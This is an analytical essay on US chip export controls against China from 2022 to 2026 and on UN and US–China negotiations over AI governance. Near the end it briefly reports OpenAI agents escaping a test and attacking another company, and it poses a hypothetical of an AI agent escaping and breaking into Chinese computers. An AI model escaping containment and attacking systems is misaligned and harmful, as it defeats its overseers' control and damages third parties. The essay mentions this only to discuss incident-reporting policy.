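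The United States can control most of the AI chip supply chain if a handful of friendly governments cooperate. It also claims direct authority over foreign companies through its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and every advanced chip factory uses some. Proposals to limit compute by treaty depend on the same chokepoints.

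China has never received an EUV machine, so SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine circuits with older equipment in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more dies. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

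The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment. It would normally refuse licences to supply advanced factories in China, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, it would consider applications case by case if an American or allied company owned the factory.

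Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links but similar processing power. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test and added a limit on performance density, the processing power per square millimetre of chip. The National Law Review explains that the limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to equal a restricted one. BIS also began to require licences for Chinese-headquartered buyers in any country, according to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but enough memory bandwidth to be useful for running models.

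Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a further series of rules that began in December 2024, when BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, sellers anywhere would have needed a licence for advanced chips and for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

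The American administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, but by August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 it stopped presuming refusal of applications to export the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and began reviewing them case by case. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list any remote users from China and seven other places. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the processing power a seller exports may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

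Other changes tightened the controls. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that they covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole history of the controls as an expansion "in fits and starts".

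### Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers

China's most direct response has been to make its own chips, above all through Huawei. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It expects Huawei's chips to have the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

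A third of Huawei's chips also depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply, and 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The other 510,000 rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or have smuggled in. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could remain at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

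Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia connects 72 chips in its standard rack, while Huawei already connects 384 and plans systems of up to 8,192. These larger systems, which the Chinese industry calls supernodes, use more electricity, have more parts that can fail and spend more time moving data between distant chips. *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks* (Cao, 2026) also lists cost and scale as remaining difficulties. China is well placed to supply the extra electricity, since *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that the country is building power capacity on a vast scale.

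Software has been as much of an obstacle as hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

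Huawei has made more progress in running finished models, which is easier than training them. DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training on Chinese chips may be improving too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

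Chinese companies have an interest in sounding confident. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei-Led Chinese Domestic Chip Firms largely Overcome U.S. Compute Curbs*. Epoch AI's production figures for 2026 do not support that claim. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker, has reported beating Nvidia's H200, but only on selected measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026).

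### Building models with less compute

Chinese developers have also learned to use fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or fragment of text, which reduces the computation needed at each step. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 and says its new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters perform as well as one with two or three trillion.

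A developer can also save through distillation, which means putting questions to a more capable model and training its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of research that another company paid for, but that company can try to stop it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese development. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a much larger model, partly because of those safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter.

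Companies still need chips when their methods become more efficient, because they can use the computing power they save to train larger models. American companies can also adopt the methods that Chinese developers publish, and they have more chips to run them on.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have brought restricted chips into China since the controls began, often through companies in Southeast Asia. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips.

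Chinese firms have also obtained foreign parts for their own chips. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan and memory from South Korean suppliers. Huawei was therefore less self-sufficient than it appeared, since some of its parts came from factories that the controls were meant to stop from supplying it.

Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but would not bring its output level with Nvidia's. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and Huawei would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

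### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and often legal. The controls mostly governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

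In its press release, BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, a small cluster by current standards.

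Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing work among sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Stan reports that BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, and that it threatened import restrictions and new licence rules against governments that tolerate evasion.

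The rule seems to have had some effect already. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, usually publishes a major release every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 per cent from the end of October.

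The licence requirement applies only if suppliers know how a data centre will use the chips, so enforcement will depend on what suppliers know about their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how China uses its compute without rules obliging suppliers to check their customers' identity. The November rule raised the penalty in the inequality for third countries and their data centres, but detection is still weak.

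### Discouraging purchases from Nvidia

China has also turned away some chips the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025, soon after the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the chip. Officials then urged companies to avoid it. In September the internet regulator told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

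Nvidia's sales don't reliably show how much this pressure achieved. Geopolitechs notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but American licensing had blocked the sales for almost all of that period.

This policy is closer to sovereign override than anything else China has done about chips. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, so the government was making them give up useful compute to build a market for Huawei. This was a sovereignty premium in Das's sense, though the government may also have been bargaining for a better chip. The H20 was a weak chip, and refusing large numbers of H200s would mean giving up far more compute.

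### The rare-earth licences of October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. Manufacturers need some of them for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals. Some car factories in the United States and Europe had to pause production. The two governments reached a truce in June, and in early July the United States lifted restrictions it had placed on chip-design software only weeks earlier.

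The dispute grew again in the autumn. On 29 September BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm of which they owned at least half. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, a requirement that copied the idea behind America's foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case.

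Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*) and halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade.

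China won these concessions because it could hurt the United States for enforcing the controls. American factories needed the magnets within weeks, and new mines and refineries take years to build. Neither domestic chips nor smuggling had given China that kind of influence over the controls themselves.

The concessions had limits. The United States did not allow sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and a year later it restricted remote access. On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi, Trump announced that he would permit H200 sales. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for them and the US government was to receive a quarter of the revenue, so rare earths may have had little to do with the decision. China's advantage will also shrink if China keeps using it, because every threat gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries.

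### How far behind China was in late 2026

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that its computing power is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, within a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite pictures of the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips it had probably installed.

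That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, at most two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, well below Colossus 2's current capacity.

China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power than in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, over two-fifths of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include data centres that do no AI work. Chips therefore seem to be China's main shortage, as one would expect if the controls were working.

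Chinese models are closer still. The best are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, while the leading American models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon faces no chip controls. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general lag of open models in September at about 4.4 months.

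The lag is longer for some skills, including cybersecurity, where Epoch AI (2026) found a wider gap that October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a British and American government test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The model was given 41 software flaws to exploit. It did not manage to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, on any of them, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5.

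The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what those models could do rather than what customers could get from them. All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is greater than the published figures.

### Why compute lags more than model quality

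China has a small fraction of America's AI chips, yet its best models are only months behind. One reason is that training a single model takes only a small part of a country's compute. The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied to a model's parameters once its training run reached 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the equivalent of 81,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed would finish a run of that size in about 36 days. Huawei's software would probably make the run slower, but a site like Horinger could still complete it. A country with fourteen such sites could train fourteen of these models at once, but the models would not be proportionally better.

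Better methods also turn a gap in compute into a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a quarter every year. A developer with R times less compute than the leader would then reach that level after

lag in years = log R ÷ log 4

With a quarter of the leader's compute it would be one year behind, and with a sixteenth, two years. The fourteenfold gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger would mean a lag of almost two years. But the lags researchers measured in 2026 were three to seven months, which correspond to a compute gap of only about 1.4 to 2.2 times.

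Chinese developers must therefore be making up most of the difference in other ways. They concentrate their chips on a few models, while American companies divide a larger supply among more projects and customers. They have rented and smuggled American chips that do not appear in figures for Huawei's output. They also distill American models and read published research, and following a method that works takes less compute than finding it. The November rule and the new safeguards against distillation weaken two of these advantages, which is why The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the outlook for these companies so bleakly.

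A shortage of compute also has effects that tests of a model's ability do not measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would matter more for its economy and security. If two countries have equally good models but one has a twentieth of the other's chips, it can run only about a twentieth as many copies. It can also run fewer experiments, so it may find fewer new methods on its own.

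### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency

Supporters think the controls have gained the United States several years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years until at least 2030. It calculates that even if Chinese memory factories expand much faster than expected, Huawei would produce at most 18 per cent as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

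Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei customers it could not have won on merit. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. When Chinese developers have to use Ascend chips, they find faults, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive to the next developer. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way. But China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and announced the *Made in China 2025* plan a year later. As with India's reactors, the outside restrictions probably sped up a policy that already existed.

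Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China makes 1 unit of compute a year and would import 10 more if there were no controls. The controls stop those imports but raise the growth of China's own production from 40 to 80 per cent a year.

| Year | With imports allowed | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
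| 5 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

For the first four years, the controls leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have, and from the fifth year they leave it with more. If they raised growth only to 60 per cent, China would not have more until the seventh year. In the first case, someone who expects the next four years of AI to be decisive would keep the controls, but someone planning for 2040 would not.

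The controls slow China without slowing the frontier, because American companies continue to train larger models while China waits for chips. This delay benefits the United States, but it would help make AI safer only if the United States used its lead to proceed more carefully, or offered to relax the controls in return for limits that both countries kept.

Evidence that could settle the dispute should start to appear in 2027. Once the stockpile of foreign memory runs out, Huawei's output will show what Chinese factories can do alone. If it stays near 1 per cent of Nvidia's, the controls are delaying China's progress. If it is several times higher, Chinese industry is improving faster than Epoch AI expects. Moonshot's release dates will also be useful, but only when compared with those of developers that never rented chips abroad, because the safeguards against distillation took effect at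 around the same time as the November rule.

Chinese companies' purchases when both governments leave them free to choose would also be useful evidence. If they kept ordering Huawei's Ascend chips while Nvidia's H200s were on sale, Ascend would no longer need protection. So far they have preferred Nvidia. It is hardest to establish how quickly China would have advanced without the controls. The best available comparison is with Chinese industries that the United States did not restrict. If Chinese firms replaced foreign suppliers just as quickly in those industries, the controls did little to speed up self-sufficiency in chips.

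## The United States and proposals for global AI rules at the UN

No international agreement supports the American chip controls. The United States does not want an agreement that would restrict its own AI, but many other governments do. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. At that debate the United States rejected global rules before anyone had drafted a text, which is the earliest point at which a state can refuse consent.

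### What the UN can require

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can debate almost any subject, set up new bodies and call conferences to write treaties, but its resolutions on matters like AI are only recommendations. In 2017 a conference called by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with 122 states in favour. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the ban binds none of them.

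The Security Council can give binding orders, usually about particular conflicts, but it has also made general rules. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could oblige every state to keep dangerous AI models away from such groups.

The Council could not, however, impose a rule on either of the leading AI powers against its will. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution, even one directed at themselves, and all five would have to consent to removing the veto from the UN Charter. In the inequality, p, the chance that the Council would punish the United States or China over AI, is therefore zero unless that state agrees. Smaller states have no veto, so the Council could in principle enforce AI limits on them if the permanent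 members agreed.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that work only on AI, and gave neither any power over governments or companies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who are to give independent advice on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). They work from existing research and cannot demand to see a company's models. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing them and lost by 117 votes to 2. It has no veto in the Assembly, but a panel that can only publish reports posed little threat to it.

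The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended its July 2026 session in Geneva, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Tony Oweke, who helped to secure both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that members cannot review the bodies' mandates until 2027 or 2028. Even a stronger mandate would not bind a state that rejected it.

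### The American refusals

Klare reports that on 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that heavy regulation encourages concentration of power, stifles innovation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he also called preoccupation with "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. A day earlier, Trump had offered the General Assembly an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. The administration was evidently willing to consider some international verification, even though it rejected international control of AI.

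In June 2026, American officials offered other governments an alternative at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains. According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs and contrasted with trying to build every layer of the technology at home. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau then dismissed global AI governance, whether through the UN or a new organisation led by China, as a "myth".

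The United States gives up nothing under innovation sovereignty, because it already has most of the world's AI compute. Its partners would specialise in some parts of the technology and rely on others, often American companies, for the rest, which is close to the opposite of strategic autonomy. Washington also asked for this trust at an awkward moment, less than two weeks after it had cut foreigners off from two American models.

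Trump himself told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected outright what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and that his government would encourage the technology while watching it closely (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation quotes Kratsios as telling the Security Council the next day that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

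The emphasis of the American argument changed between September 2025 and September 2026. In 2025 Kratsios had treated the gravest risks as an ideological distraction. By late September 2026 the administration was agreeing with China to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, which suggests that it took some risks seriously. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a clear statement of a high cost of compliance (C), and it fits Khodjaev's thesis well.

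But the refusal may be due as much to Trump's view of the UN as to the value of AI. In January 2026 he ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, most of which had nothing to do with strategic technology. The previous administration already considered AI important enough to keep advanced chips from China, yet in March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote. The American attitude to UN discussion of AI therefore depends on who is president. It is harder to say whether the same is true of binding limits, because the 2024 resolution did not require the United States to give up anything, and no administration has yet faced a proposal that did.

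The United States has also suffered very little for its refusal. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. Yet Landau counted more than 20 countries behind the American declaration on AI opportunity, and no government has proposed penalising the United States for its stance. A state can be isolated in a debate without suffering the consequences of exclusion (X).

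### China's support for the UN

China presents itself as a defender of the UN. When asked in September 2026 whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, its foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

China has also built its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026). The organisation gives China a forum where the United States has no veto, and it may help countries that lack compute.

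China's proposals protect national choice at least as firmly as the American ones. In a position paper submitted to the UN in July 2026, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own AI development path and suppliers, and that no country should have to take sides. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated this at the Security Council in September and criticised exclusive technology blocs, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). These demands are aimed mainly at American export controls. If other states accepted them, China would be freed from a restraint without taking on a new one.

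China's position paper contains one proposal that could lead to outside checks, a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. But each government could apply a common standard to its own companies and publish the results, without foreign inspectors. Neither the paper, as Tao and Sun describe it, nor Fu's speech, as Yicai summarises it, offers to let outsiders into Chinese laboratories.

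Allowing tests of released models would be a small concession for China, because the best Chinese models are open-weight and outsiders can already examine them. Giving inspectors access to unreleased models, training runs and the data centres used for them would be a much larger concession, because the inspectors might learn how far Chinese developers had got, which foreign chips they were using and where those chips came from.

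China has accepted intrusive inspection before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have since made hundreds of visits there, many of them to commercial chemical plants. The United States accepts the same inspections, so China was not the only one opening its facilities. Both countries had also concluded that chemical weapons were of little military use to them, which made C small. This suggests that China has no fixed objection to foreign inspectors, but not that it would admit them to laboratories it considers vital.

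While the United States refuses global rules, China can praise them with little risk of being asked to comply. If China offered to open one large training site to inspection in return for the United States doing the same, that would be better evidence of its intentions than speeches in favour of the UN.

### Russia and France

Russia objects to outside control almost as firmly as the United States, though in more diplomatic language. Its deputy ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. He also wanted international talks to be held between governments and to proceed by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report from China's state news agency. Under consensus, any participant can block a decision, so every state would have the power that the veto gives five states in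 the Council. Russia is far behind the leaders in AI and might gain from limits on them, but it has apparently put its own freedom of action first.

Of the Council's permanent members, France has been the most active in favour of rules. It used its month as Council president to convene the September meeting, the Council's first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged governments to write common rules within the UN and to strengthen oversight.

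President Emmanuel Macron also argued for strategic autonomy. He told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models, and be able to audit the systems it uses, instead of relying on a few private companies, the Global Times reports. He also said that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. In his view, France needs independent expertise both to compete and to check what others have built.

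France followed up on 9 November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and calls for quick results on incident reporting and verification. France has gone further than the other permanent members in asking for verification, but it has less to lose than the United States or China if inspectors slow the leading developers.

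### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway led a separate appeal, published on 21 September 2026, shortly before the Council met. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge its risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

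Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed the call at the start, along with the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are in Europe (Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain), and the other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker his own global agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies.

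None of the first signatories has companies that compete with the leading American or Chinese developers on equal terms, so mandatory testing would burden them much less than it would burden the United States or China. Their concern can still be sincere, because they would share the harm from an accident in a laboratory they cannot inspect, and a rule on frontier models would mostly protect rather than restrict them. But their signatures are weak evidence of how the leading AI states would behave under the same rule.

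The signatories have ways to apply pressure. The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's lithography machines, and the European Commission helps govern access to one of the world's largest markets. The Call for Control does not propose using either, and it suggests no penalty for a state that stays out. Its use of the word "explore" also commits supporters to very little.

### What the United States and China agreed

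Three days after Trump denounced a "globalist scheme", he and Xi Jinping finished a summit in Washington with an agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI at trade talks earlier that month, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

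Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparatory talks for the United States, said he wanted it and China to agree on the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and private groups that misuse AI, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. A few months earlier, agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

The published terms require the two governments to meet again and create the channel, and little else. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, they do not specify which incidents count or what warning each side must give the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).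 A government could therefore stay silent about a serious accident without clearly breaking the agreement.

Bessent set out plans for the November round in a speech in New York. The two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether their officials also held the separate round of the dialogue promised for that month.

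BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling what the word means. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's later statement that the two had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more decisions but is looser, since an officer who takes two seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is arguably "involved". Another state would also struggle to verify it.

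The summit did not settle the dispute over compute. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disagreements.

### Whether narrow deals can replace enforcement

An incident channel needs no enforcement when both sides gain by using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company's AI agent escapes and starts breaking into Chinese computers. If the United States says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that China mistakes this for a deliberate attack and responds in a way that does the United States 200 units of harm, so the expected harm from silence is 40 units. If a warning would prevent the misunderstanding and do only 15 units of harm through embarrassment and revealed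 secrets, the United States will send one.

Suppose the company catches the agent before it reaches anyone else's computers. The chance of a Chinese misunderstanding falls to perhaps 1 per cent, so silence has an expected loss of only 2, and the United States keeps the incident to itself. With these figures, a government stays silent whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is below 7.5 per cent. Governments would therefore use a voluntary channel to warn about accidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway, but would report few of the near misses that could help both countries prevent the next accident.

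States have sometimes turned voluntary warnings into a duty. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders, and to give them specified information about it. The convention sets no penalty for failing to notify, but other countries can detect radiation from an accident that a state tries to hide. They may have nothing to detect when an AI incident happens inside a company's own network.

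Supporters of the US–China talks can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. In 1987 they agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile bases. But while the hotline helped the two sides manage their rivalry, it did little to slow it. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold in the 24 years between the hotline and the agreement on inspections.

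Contacts between the United States and China have also tended to break down. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. The new dialogue began within trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw the new American chip restrictions as a test of the improved relationship.

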